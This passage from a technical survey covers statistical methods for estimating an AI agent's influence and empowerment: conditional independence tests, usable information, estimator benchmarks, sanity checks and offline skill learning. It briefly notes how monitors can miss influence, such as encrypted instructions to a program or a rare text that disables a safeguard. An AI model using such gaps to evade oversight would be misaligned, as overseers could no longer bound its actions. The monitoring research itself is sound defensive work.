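If an agent has no influence given its starting state, then its action and the outcome are conditionally independent given that state. Conditional independence is even harder to test than ordinary independence. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the state is continuous, no valid test has any power. If a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time in every case without influence, it also detects real influence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the influence takes and however large the sample.

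A continuous state can hide a common cause in its later digits. For example, the state might be a temperature whose digits after the tenth decimal place determine both what the agent does and what happens next. Given the exact temperature, the action makes no difference. But a developer never sees exactly the same temperature twice, so the data look just as they would if the action had caused the outcome. A test that must not raise an alarm when the hidden digits are responsible therefore cannot raise one when the action is. In a test of ordinary independence, a developer can always shuffle the outcomes to see how much apparent dependence arises by chance, and so control the false alarm rate.

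*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) examines a weaker requirement, that the false alarm rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, though it may take longer for some distributions than for others. Even under this requirement, no test eventually detects every form of dependence, but Sutherland constructs one that eventually detects all dependence above a chosen strength. Nobody can say in advance how large a sample this test needs, so it offers no guarantee for a log of fixed length.

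There are two useful exceptions. If the state takes one of a limited number of values, the developer can test each value separately. And if the agent's policy is known, a conditional randomization test works even for continuous states:

1. Keep every recorded state and outcome, and replace each action with a new one drawn from the policy's probabilities for that state.
2. Calculate any score of dependence for this artificial log, and repeat the process until there are 999 artificial logs.
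3. Report influence if the real log's score is among the 50 highest of the 1,000.

If the agent has no influence, the real log is statistically no different from the artificial ones, so the false alarm rate is at most 5% for any sample size. This holds even if the score comes from a badly trained critic, although such a critic will miss more real influence. The operator of a language model agent can often run this test, because the model assigns an explicit probability to every token (piece of text) it writes.

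### Measuring something easier

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computing power would reveal the plans. For someone who cannot break the code, they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define the information that a particular family of predictors 𝒱, such as neural networks of a certain size, can use:

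$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f(Y)]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f(Y\mid X)]$$

The usable information that X carries about Y is the lowest average loss any predictor in a given family can achieve on Y without seeing X, minus the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. If the family contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. Decrypting a message doesn't change its mutual information with the plans it describes, but it raises the message's usable information about them. Usable information can also differ between predicting Y from X and predicting X from Y, because some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

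Usable information comes with a guarantee that mutual information lacks. If the family of predictors is not too complex and its losses are bounded, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, however large the true mutual information is. For one family of linear predictors, with actions, outcomes and weights all of size at most 1, a million samples give an error of at most 0.04 nats with 99% confidence.

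A developer can thus certify that no predictor in a given family improves by more than a small amount when it sees the agent's actions. This is weaker than certifying that the agent has little influence. If an agent sends encrypted instructions to a program that holds the key, a monitor without the key may find almost no usable information, even though the program carries out every instruction. The lookup table is an extreme case, since even a large neural network trained on a thousand of its entries would learn nothing about the rest.

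Ozair and colleagues replace the KL divergence instead. Their Wasserstein dependency measure is the cost of turning shuffled pairs into real ones, when moving a pair costs as much as the distance it travels. It can be written as

$$I_{\mathcal W}(X;Y)=\max_f\;\mathbb E_p[f]-\mathbb E_q[f]$$

where p again stands for real pairs and q for shuffled ones, and the critic f may not change faster than its inputs do. Both terms are plain averages without exponentials, so rare pairs no longer dominate the estimate. The measure also gives more weight to outcomes that are far apart. In exchange, the developer has to choose a distance between outcomes, and the result is no longer in bits. Nor does the change help with the lookup table, because a sample that looks independent does so under any measure.

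### Upper bounds that hold

One upper bound needs no data at all. An agent that takes n steps and has |A| actions available at each one satisfies

$$I \le H(A^n) \le n\log_2|A|$$

This cap applies to both potential and effective empowerment, and to agents that react to what they observe. With five actions and ten steps, it is 23.2 bits.

Similarly, an agent's influence on an outcome cannot exceed the uncertainty about that outcome given the starting state. This uncertainty is at most the average loss of any predictor that sees the state but not the action. McAllester and Stratos show that this loss can be measured reliably even when it is large. If a predictor's loss on a single outcome never exceeds 10 bits, 10,000 runs are enough to determine its average loss to within 0.16 bits, with 99% confidence. The bound is most useful for things that should not change. If an alarm stays on in all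 10,000 runs, the developer can be 99% confident that the alarm's entropy, and therefore the agent's effective influence on it, is below 0.006 bits, however complicated the agent's actions are. The developer must also check that the predictable outcome is the right one, since an alarm that is always off gives the same low bound.

The cap on outcomes is of little use when the outcome varies for unknown reasons. In that case, the developer can run each action twice from the same starting state. Suppose the lookup table's outcome is a switch that ends up on half the time. Two runs of the same action always agree if the action determines the switch, and agree half the time if it has no effect. If they agree with probability m, the influence is at most 2m − 1 nats. If the developer runs 10,000 randomly chosen actions twice each and the results agree in half of the pairs, the developer can be 99%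 confident that the influence is below about 0.04 bits, no matter how many actions are possible. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which assumes that every sample is drawn independently. The method requires an environment that can be reset exactly, with fresh randomness on each run.

When actions and outcomes come from short lists, ordinary sampling is enough to give a confidence interval for the mutual information between them. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) constructs intervals that are valid for any distribution over finite lists and any sample size. It bounds how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities, then how much that difference can change the mutual information.

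Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, determined how many samples a test needs to distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε nats. Let d₁ be the number of possible actions or the number of possible outcomes, whichever is larger, and d₂ the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the necessary and sufficient number is

$$\min\left\{\frac{d_1^{3/4}\,d_2^{1/4}}{\varepsilon},\;\frac{d_1^{2/3}\,d_2^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}}\right\}$$

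For the earlier agent with 16 actions and 100 outcomes, this formula gives about 1,800 samples to detect 0.05 bits, and a real test would need some multiple of that. With 1,000 possible starting states, the formula for conditional mutual information gives about 320,000 samples. Testing each state separately would take 1.8 million, but the conditional test needs fewer because it combines weak evidence from many states. For a 40-bit action and a switch, detecting 1 bit takes about 200 million samples, far fewer than the trillion entries in the table.

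Assumptions about the form of the dependence can also replace a large sample. If a developer knows that an action and its outcome are jointly Gaussian, and measures a correlation of 0.9 in 1,000 samples, the 99% confidence interval for the mutual information runs from about 1.1 to 1.3 bits. This gives an upper bound as well as a lower one. The guarantee doesn't hold if the action and outcome are not jointly Gaussian, as with the earlier machine that moves in a random direction. A developer can partly check a less restrictive assumption, that only a few underlying variables account for the dependence.

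### A button press and a thousand tokens

If an agent can only press a button or leave it alone, and an alarm is then either on or off, we know without any data that the agent's influence on the alarm is at most 1 bit. Suppose the developer presses the button in 5,000 runs and leaves it alone in another 5,000, and the alarm is on after half of the runs in each group. With 99% confidence, both true rates are within 2.5 percentage points of one half, so the influence is below 0.002 bits. This bound also applies to potential empowerment, because the developer has tried every action available to the agent.

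If the action is a text of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, the cap on influence is 16,610 bits, which has no practical use. The formula for finite lists gives a sample size with more than 3,000 digits. Someone who has only a log of the texts and their effects can almost never certify more than 47 bits of influence from a million runs. An operator who knows the token probabilities could certify hundreds of bits if the texts are varied enough and a decoder can recover them from their effects.

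The developer can get an upper bound for the text if the outcome is narrow, such as whether a particular safeguard is still active. If the safeguard's state is predictable, the loss of a predictor that ignores the text is that bound. Otherwise, the developer can run each text twice to get one. Neither method is likely to give a useful number if the outcome is an entire web page of unpredictable content.

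Even for the safeguard, these bounds only apply to texts chosen the way the experiment chose them. If one text in a billion switches the safeguard off, a million random texts have a 0.1% chance of including it, and a very low upper bound on the influence of random texts would be correct. An agent that knows the right text still has one bit of empowerment, so the developer also needs to know something about how the safeguard works.

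## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

An estimator gives a number even when it has failed. A result of 0.3 bits could mean that an agent has little influence, or that the true value is 4 bits and a weak critic has underestimated it. Researchers compare estimators on artificial data for which they know the true mutual information. These comparisons show which methods to avoid, but they can't show that a method works on a particular agent's data, so a developer also has to run checks on that data.

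### Tests with known answers

Exact formulas for mutual information exist for only a few distributions, such as the Gaussian, but a reversible transformation of either variable leaves the mutual information unchanged. A tester can start with a Gaussian pair and reversibly bend or stretch each variable until the data look nothing like a Gaussian. In 2023 Paweł Czyż and colleagues used this idea to build a suite of 40 test problems, which became the standard. The variables have between 1 and 50 dimensions, and some have heavy tails or lie along spirals. The true mutual information is always between 0.18 and 1.71 nats, and every variable is continuous. Results on the suite are therefore little evidence of how well an estimator works when influence is strong or when an agent chooses from a list of commands.

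Foresti and colleagues published a broader benchmark in July 2026. Their synthetic problems have true values from 0 to 10 nats, and some bend the data with trained neural networks. They also built tests from real images by drawing two labels that share a known amount of information and replacing each with a random image from that class. As long as each image reveals its class, the two images share exactly as much information as the labels did. Another version uses brightness instead of class.

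The table gives the error in nats at the highest true value in each image test. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. For CIFAR-10, a neural network first compressed each photograph to 16 or 512 numbers. WKL is another nearest-neighbour method, and MINDE-C and MINDE-J are two versions of the diffusion-based estimator.

| Estimator | MNIST pixels, class (true value 2.3) | MNIST pixels, brightness (true value 5) | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers (true value 2.3) | CIFAR-10, 512 numbers (true value 2.3) |
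|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| WKL | Too slow | Too slow | 2.30 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | Unstable |
| MINDE-J | Unstable | Unstable | 6.50 | Unstable |

No estimator is best on every test. KSG is almost exact on 16 numbers but can't finish running on pixels. MINDE-C is best on the strong brightness dependence but worse than every critic on the compressed photographs, because it has to model everything about both images, including what they don't share. In the synthetic tests with one to three dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods beat the critics, especially at high values. With 64 dimensions and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats for Gaussian variables but only 50 for uniform variables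 with the same dependence.

Numerical precision also limits how high an estimate can go. Two Gaussian variables with 6.56 nats of mutual information have a correlation within a millionth of 1, which is barely distinguishable from a perfect correlation in single precision. Foresti and colleagues found that estimates in their low-dimensional tests stopped rising at about this level.

They recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators, because their critics failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels and were nearly perfect on the compressed versions. Compression is riskier when measuring an agent's impact. It can only remove mutual information, and it was harmless here because the compressed photographs still showed the class, the only information the pairs shared. With an agent, nobody knows in advance which details of an outcome its actions affect. For example, a network trained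 to recognise furniture may discard the small status light that shows whether an alarm is on.

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-designed estimator with *MIST*, a neural network that takes a whole data set as input and outputs an estimate of its mutual information. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic data sets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples. It takes about 0.0006 seconds per estimate, compared with 0.02 for KSG, 2.75 for MINE and 123 for MINDE. On data sets of 300 to 500 samples, its average squared error was 0.28 for families of distributions it had seen in training, compared with 27 for KSG. For unseen families, its error was 8.8, compared with 43 for KSG.

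MIST's accuracy depends on how closely new data resemble its training data, and even the unseen families came from the same generator. One version also predicts a range for the true value. In 27.5% of cases from unseen families, the true value was above the top of the widest range this version can give, so a penalty based on the top of the range would have been too low. In another 15.8%, the true value was below the bottom. As a partial safeguard, Gritsai and colleagues measure how far a data set is from the training examples in the network's internal representation. Larger distances tended to go with larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The researchers also name discrete data as a likely source of problems, which matters for any agent that chooses from a list of commands.

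### The latent dimension

A camera image may contain thousands of numbers, but if an agent can move only one arm, its actions affect the image through a handful of joint angles. The latent dimension is the number of underlying variables that account for the dependence between the actions and the image. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the latent dimension, rather than the number of measurements, determines how many samples a neural estimator needs.

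Their argument starts from a simple Gaussian model with K pairs of variables. Each pair has a correlation of ρ, so the total information in bits is

$$I = -\frac{K}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

In any finite sample, unrelated variables also show some correlation by chance, and the strongest chance pattern grows with the number of variables. The real dependence stands out only if the number of samples N satisfies

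$$N > \frac{K(1-\rho)^2}{2\rho^2}$$

If 4 bits are spread over 10 pairs, each correlation is 0.65 and a few samples are enough. Over 100 pairs, each correlation is 0.23 and the minimum is about 550 samples. Over 500 pairs, it is about 18,000. For weak correlations the minimum is roughly 0.36 K²/I, so doubling the latent dimension quadruples it. The paper's approximate formula has a constant four times as large, which does not follow from the exact formula. The minimum grows with the square of the dimension because extra dimensions both leave less information in each pair and create more chance patterns. This is the minimum for detecting any dependence at all, and an accurate estimate needs more samples.

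To test the idea with nonlinear data, Abdelaleem and colleagues took ten pairs of variables sharing 4 bits and used two random neural networks to turn each side into 500 numbers. With only 256 samples, their procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. On the same problem, KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, and the two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits even with 16,384 samples. With 16,384 samples, their procedure gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, a narrower interval that no longer contained the true value.

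The advantage disappeared as the latent dimension grew. With 100 underlying pairs, InfoNCE recovered only part of the 4 bits from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 pairs its estimate stayed far below the true value.

Tests on images gave similar results. In one, each sample consisted of two different MNIST images of the same digit, one rotated and rescaled, the other covered with noise. The images share only the digit's identity, so their mutual information is 3.32 bits, and 16,384 pairs gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, the method would have underestimated it. On CIFAR-10 photographs, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 pairs. With a network pretrained on such photographs, the estimate settled quickly at about 3 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues treat this as an empirical upper limit on what the estimator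 can reach. The true mutual information could be higher, because the pretrained network may have discarded something that the images share.

### Do agents' data have a low latent dimension?

None of these benchmarks contains an agent's actions and their outcomes, so they leave this question open. There is a good argument that simple physical systems qualify. In the linear approximation, the sensitivity matrix for one motor and ten steps has only ten columns, so the dependence has at most ten dimensions, even if the outcome is an image with a million pixels. The pendulum agent that Zhao and colleagues trained from images is consistent with this argument.

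If a software agent writes a 1,000-word document and the outcome is the stored file, nearly every word is a separate choice, so the latent dimension may be close to the length of the text. If the outcome is whether a safeguard is still active, the outcome has a single dimension. Developers can therefore often lower the latent dimension by measuring a narrower outcome.

But a low dimension is not enough to make an estimate trustworthy. The six-digit code that opens an account has a yes-or-no effect, but a critic cannot learn that effect if it has never seen the right code. The formula above assumes smooth, Gaussian dependence, and Abdelaleem and colleagues give no guarantee for other cases. They attribute the underestimation with fewer than 4,000 MNIST pairs to the digits forming separate clusters. An agent's commands, permissions and error messages are likely to form clusters too.

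A developer can check directly whether the latent dimension is low. The critic that Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend compresses the action and the outcome into short lists of numbers and compares the lists. The developer trains it with lists of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the estimate stops rising. If it levels off at 8, about eight numbers are enough to capture the dependence that this critic can find. Levelling off is good evidence only if the estimate also stays the same as more data come in, because the estimate stays near zero at every length when samples are scarce.

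### A checking procedure

The check that takes the least effort is to remove the dependence between actions and outcomes and test whether the estimate falls to zero. The developer shuffles the actions among the runs or, if the starting states differ, redraws them from the agent's policy, as in the conditional randomization test. They then retrain the estimator from scratch and compute the estimate on pairs it did not train on, as *DEMI* (Liao, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) does. Repeating this twenty times shows how large an estimate chance alone can produce. The estimator fails the check if the estimate stays clearly above zero, like the 0.11 bits that counting gave for an agent without influence.

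An estimator that always gives zero passes this check. WKL's errors on the 16-number photographs equalled the true value every time, as they would if it always gave zero. The developer should therefore also plant a dependence of known size. For each run, the developer flips a coin, adds the result to the action, and writes a copy with a 10% error rate into the outcome. Since the coin is unrelated to everything else, the estimate should rise by 0.531 bits. A smaller rise means that the estimator misses influence of this kind. A copy in a separate column would be too easy to find, so it should go where real influence might appear, such as one field in a long web page, without overwriting anything the agent affects.

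The planted test also has to use data with as many dimensions as the real data. Liao and colleagues found that MINE and SMILE overestimated mutual information between 20-dimensional Gaussian variables and underestimated it between 50-dimensional ones. A correction learned from low-dimensional data could therefore make estimates on higher-dimensional data worse.

Song and Ermon propose two further checks that work even when nobody knows the true value. One uses the data processing inequality, under which processing data cannot create information. If the developer appends a summary of the outcome to the outcome, the estimate should stay the same. For example, an estimator would fail if adding a page's word count raised its estimate from 3 to 3.6 bits. To test this, Song and Ermon gave estimators an image and its top rows, then added a copy of the image and a smaller set of the same rows. InfoNCE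 and SMILE did well, but MINE failed on MNIST and a generative estimator failed on CIFAR-10.

The other check tests additivity. The developer pairs unrelated runs, so that each sample has two actions and two outcomes, and the estimate should double. None of the critics' estimates doubled on images unless the shared information was small. As it grew, the ratio fell from 2 towards 1. The generative estimator's result almost exactly doubled, although it had failed to give zero for unrelated data. MIST roughly passed the check with unrelated data but failed both data processing and additivity. If a penalty relies on an estimator that fails additivity, an agent that gains two independent kinds of influence may be penalized for little more than one.

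If the ratio is too low, the developer should vary the batch size. An InfoNCE estimate that rises by nearly 1 bit each time the batch doubles is at its ceiling. A second estimator can help confirm this. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that when the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE stayed near 7 while SMILE greatly overestimated it on large samples. They got accurate estimates from a version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's compressed lists to keep the critic from memorizing the data.

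The developer then tests whether the estimate depends on the amount of data. Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into γ equal parts, estimate the mutual information in each part, and repeat this for every γ from 1 to 10. For many estimators the error is roughly proportional to one over the number of samples, and therefore to γ. The averages then lie near a straight line:

$$\hat I(\gamma) = c + b\gamma$$

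The value c, where the line reaches γ = 0, is the estimate for unlimited data. If the points curve, the largest values of γ are dropped, and the estimate is declared unreliable if the points still curve once the range is down to γ = 5. For an agent, each part should consist of whole runs, since steps within a run depend on one another.

A straight line is weak evidence that the estimate is right. In the 40-problem suite, the six results flagged as unreliable are all within 0.04 nats of the true value, while the least accurate results were not flagged. For a spiral in five dimensions with a true value of 1.02 nats, a small critic's estimate of 0.64 ± 0.04 was not flagged, but a larger critic's estimate of 1.04 ± 0.08 was. Going by the published figures, the interval contained the true value in 23 of the 40 problems. In the other 17 the estimate was too low, which is the more dangerous error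 when the estimate is used as a penalty.

The spiral shows why the developer should also vary the critic's size and the random seed that sets its starting weights. If estimates differ between seeds by more than the reported interval, the interval is too narrow. If they keep rising as the critic gets larger, the true value is probably higher still. Foresti and colleagues found that network size made little difference in their one-dimensional tests, but a result from such simple data doesn't justify skipping this check.

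The last step is to report an interval and say what it covers. The interval from the straight line reflects the scatter between parts of the data, but not a mistake that every part shares. The estimate also depends on which data are used to compute it. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the score on held-out data peaks, then report the score on the training data at that point. In their tests, this was more accurate than reporting the held-out score, which was consistently too low. However, the training score is not a lower bound, even on average, so a developer who wants to state that an agent has at least a certain influence should report the held-out score.

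Some systems produce wide intervals with any estimator because, as Foresti and colleagues point out, a rare event can carry much of the information. Suppose an agent does nothing 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of 1,024 actions, each with its own outcome. Its influence is 0.18 bits, but with 1,000 samples even a perfect critic's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. Estimating the influence of an agent that rarely does anything consequential therefore takes a much larger sample than its low average influence suggests.

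### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to compare three sets of permissions for an agent that maintains a server: reading files, editing them, and administering the system. The developer does 16,384 runs in each setting. In each run, the developer resets the server, picks one of 256 commands at random, and records 500 measurements an hour later. The estimator is InfoNCE, with a batch size of 1,024 unless the table gives another. The planted dependence consists of four coin flips, each copied with a 10% error rate, for a total of 2.1 bits of mutual information. All the figures are invented.

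| Check | Correct result | Reading | Editing | Administering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled commands (bits) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rise after planting (bits) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Ratio after adding a summary | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ratio for joined runs, batch of 128 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Ratio for joined runs, batch of 1,024 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Extrapolated estimate (bits) | Unknown | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 3.7 ± 0.2 |
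| Same, with a critic four times larger | No change | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

The estimator does not show influence where there is none, and the low ratio of 1.7 resulted from a ceiling that a larger batch mostly removed. However, the estimator finds only about three quarters of the planted dependence, and a larger critic raises every estimate by more than its interval. A developer who looked only at how the estimates change with sample size would have missed both problems. For the administering agent, the estimates were 3.6 bits on all the data, 3.5 on halves and 2.9 on eighths. Plotted against the reciprocal of the sample size, these lie on a straight line that reaches 3.7 bits at unlimited data, and the developer would have accepted that figure.

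The developer should therefore not report these numbers as bits of influence. Dividing them by three quarters would not fix them, because the estimator may miss a different share of the agent's real influence than of the planted coin flips. The developer decides to report only the ranking, which is much better supported. Administering scores highest and reading lowest with either critic, the gaps are far larger than the intervals, and the estimator is about equally sensitive to the planted dependence in all three settings.

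If the estimator had recovered between 2.0 and 2.2 planted bits in every setting, and the larger critic had not changed the results, the developer could have accepted the numbers for this way of choosing commands. If it had recovered 1.6 planted bits in one setting and 0.3 in another, the developer should have rejected the ranking as well, since the agent with the lower score might have had more influence. For a penalty that must not understate influence, the only figure the developer can use is the upper limit known before the audit, which is 8 bits for a choice among 256 commands.

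## Estimating what an agent could do from records of what it did

An agent's potential empowerment is the most control that any behavior would give it. Estimating it requires measuring how much control each behavior gives and searching for the best one. A poor search makes the estimate too low, while picking the highest of many noisy measurements makes it too high.

### The highest of many estimates

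Suppose most ways of behaving give an agent 2 bits of control over the outcome, and one that is hard to find gives it 3, so its potential empowerment is 3 bits. A developer tries several of the 2-bit behaviours but misses the 3-bit one, estimates the control each gives, and reports the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits.

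| Behaviours tried | Error from the search (bits) | Error from picking the highest (bits) | Average report (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.42 | 2.42 |
| 30 | −1 | +1.02 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | −1 | +1.62 | 3.62 |

With 30 behaviours, the reported estimate is almost exactly right, but only because two errors of about 1 bit happen to cancel. More trials make the estimate less accurate, unless the missing behaviour appears in one of them.

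Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses the case where all candidates are equally good, so the whole excess comes from selection. The excess is small if one candidate is far ahead. For example, the higher estimate is 0.28 bits too high on average if two behaviours both give 3 bits, but the excess is only 0.03 bits if one gives 3 bits and the other 2.

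The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen behaviour again on new data. In the example, the second measurement averages 2 bits whatever the number of trials. This is still too low, but a developer knows the direction of the error. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler instead propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good the options are. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, this moves each estimate halfway towards the average, but like remeasuring, it does not reveal the missing behaviour.

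The same thing happens inside a capacity calculation. Suppose an agent has 16 actions, none of which affects a switch that is on half the time, and a developer tries each action 100 times. If every action gets equal weight, the estimated mutual information between action and switch is about 0.007 bits on average. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives about 0.024 bits from the same frequencies, because it puts all the probability on the two actions whose results happened to differ most.

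### Searching with a decoder

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks for both the measurement and the search. They started from Barber and Agakov's lower bound, in which a decoder q guesses the actions from their outcome, and maximized it over the distribution ω of action sequences as well:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)\;\ge\;\max_{\omega,\,q}\;H_\omega(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')\big]$$

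The method alternates between two steps. First, the agent tries some sequences, and the decoder learns to recognize them from the states they lead to. Then ω shifts towards the sequences that the decoder recognizes best. In its simplest form, the second step is

$$\omega(a\mid s)\;\propto\;2^{\,\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')]}$$

The earlier agent can wait at a door or push it, and a push opens it half the time. If the agent starts by choosing the two actions with equal probability, the best decoder assigns probability 1 to a push when the door is open and 2/3 to waiting when it is closed. The formula then lowers the probability of pushing from 0.5 to 0.464, as the first Blahut–Arimoto update did. With a perfect decoder the two methods are the same, but the networks do not need a table of every sequence and every state.

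Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against exact values in worlds with at most 400 states, using a horizon of five steps. The networks received only 20 × 20 pixel images. In a world with two rooms, the estimates averaged 0.12 bits below the true values and explained 90% of the variation in those values. In another world, empowerment was highest near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opens.

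These were open-loop plans. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced them with skills that react to the current state, and trained the decoder to predict the skill from the final state. The bound is the same, with the skill in place of the action sequence.

In a grid of four rooms where random pushes disturbed the agent, reactive skills reached the equivalent of 45.9 distinguishable states (5.52 bits), while fixed plans reached 4.7 (2.23 bits).

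Their first experiment used 30 skills, chosen with equal probability. The final state cannot provide more information about the skill than the entropy of that choice, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. With K skills, the limit is log₂ K bits. An agent that can reliably reach 1,000 states has 9.97 bits of potential empowerment, but with 30 skills the method would give less than half of that.

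Having too few skills can also lower the estimate when the true value is below the cap. In the door example, information is highest when the agent pushes 40% of the time. With two equally likely skills, it can only push half the time, which gives 0.311 bits instead of 0.322. Five equally likely skills, two of which push, reach the maximum. Ji and colleagues prove that a uniform choice of skill loses nothing if the policy can relabel skills freely, but they assume a continuous range of skills.

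Gregor and colleagues also found that the agent tends to avoid unfamiliar places. When a skill leads somewhere new, the decoder has not yet learned to recognize the skill there, so the agent gets a low reward and learns to stay away. The estimate is then too low because the agent has not explored.

A second version of their method removed the cap by treating each choice of action as part of the skill. In a world with 100 controllable states, it reached 6.64 bits, almost exactly log₂ 100. However, *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that this version's reward is biased when the environment is random, so training can settle on a worse set of skills. Learning how often to use each skill also caused problems, because the reward is noisy while both networks are still changing. According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), later methods that chose skills from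 a fixed, uniform distribution had more success on difficult control tasks.

### Reweighting a record

Both methods let the agent act out each plan or skill and observe the result. A developer with only a log cannot do this. For single actions, one solution is to give rare actions more weight.

*Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a city where 1% of people smoke, every smoker gets lung cancer, and nobody else does. Smoking and cancer share only 0.08 bits of information in this city, but the capacity is 1 bit, which is what they would share if half the city smoked. The paper's estimator gives each sample a weight, computes a nearest-neighbour estimate of the shared information from the weighted samples, and searches for the weights that maximize it. In this example, each smoker would get a weight of 50 and each non-smoker a weight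 of about 0.5.

Gao, Kannan and colleagues proved that a version of their estimator for discrete actions approaches the true capacity as the sample grows, up to an error set by how finely the weights can vary. They assume that the action and the outcome have no common causes, and the proof requires that the best distribution of actions never uses an action vastly more often than the record does. If only 10 of 1,000 people smoke, weighting smokers and non-smokers equally puts half the weight on 10 cases. If nobody smokes, the effect of smoking can't be estimated with any weighting. They expected high-dimensional actions to be much harder, because there are many more distributions to search. A long sequence of actions is an extreme case, since a log may contain each sequence only once.

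### Learning skills from unlabelled data

Garg and colleagues found a way to build longer behaviours out of recorded steps. Their method needs only transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and requires no information about what the agent was trying to do. It uses these transitions to train 50 skills that nobody has ever carried out, and predicts where each would lead.

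The prediction takes the form of a state occupancy, the distribution over the state where a skill will be at a random stopping time. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows skill z, the probability that it stops in state x is

$$\rho_z(x\mid s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_z(x\mid s')\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\delta_{x,s}$$

where δ is 1 if x is the current state s and 0 otherwise.

With probability 1 − γ the process stops immediately, and otherwise it continues from the next state s'. Training a network to make the two sides of the equation agree is called temporal-difference learning. Suppose one recorded run goes from A to B, and another goes from B to C and stays there. No run goes from A to C, but the equation can still be used to calculate the probability that a skill that takes both steps will be at C when the process stops. With γ = 0.9, this probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

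The networks represent states as lists of 256 numbers, and each skill's future as a Gaussian distribution over such lists, which makes it easy to draw samples. Garg and colleagues train the occupancies and the skills together:

1. They take a batch of recorded transitions and update the predicted occupancies so that they fit the equation better. A randomly drawn future state almost never equals the current one, so they add a second set of examples in which it does.
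2. For each skill, they calculate how a change in its action at one state would affect the mutual information between skill and future state, with everything else held fixed.
3. They adjust the skills to raise that information, minus a penalty on the squared distance between each skill's action and the recorded action.

After a million updates, they sample M futures for each of the K skills and calculate

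$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}(s)=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{z=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log_2\frac{V^z(\psi_{z,m}\mid s)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z'}V^{z'}(\psi_{z,m}\mid s)}$$

Here V is the learned occupancy and ψ is a sampled future in the network's representation. The fraction is how many times more likely that future is under the skill that produced it than under an average skill. The estimate is zero if all skills lead to the same futures, and log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, if each future can come from only one skill.

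The result is not a lower bound, because the occupancies are predictions. The search favours skills whose predicted futures differ, even if they differ only because the network is wrong. An agent that could act would discover such a mistake, but a fixed data set may contain nothing that corrects it. The penalty for departing from recorded actions limits this error.

### How well the offline method works

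Garg and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning from recorded data. They could not compute exact values in these continuous environments, so they judged the estimates by whether empowerment was high where they expected it to be. In one maze, the estimate peaked where corridors meet and fell in dead ends. In another, it collapsed at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. In a task with a four-legged robot and a ball, the estimate rose as the robot approached the ball and dropped as soon as the robot kicked it away. The estimate also fell when a robot arm lifted a cube. They attribute this to the gripper having to stay closed to hold the cube.

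They compared the maps with those from four existing methods, which they adapted to recorded data:

| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive critic | Recorded action and future state | Reasonable but noisy, with only coarse trends |
| InfoNCE with a learned model of the agent's behaviour | Recorded action and future state | No useful map |
| Donsker–Varadhan bound | Recorded action and future state | Virtually unbounded values |
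| Barber–Agakov bound with learned skill labels | Skill and future state | At its ceiling almost everywhere |

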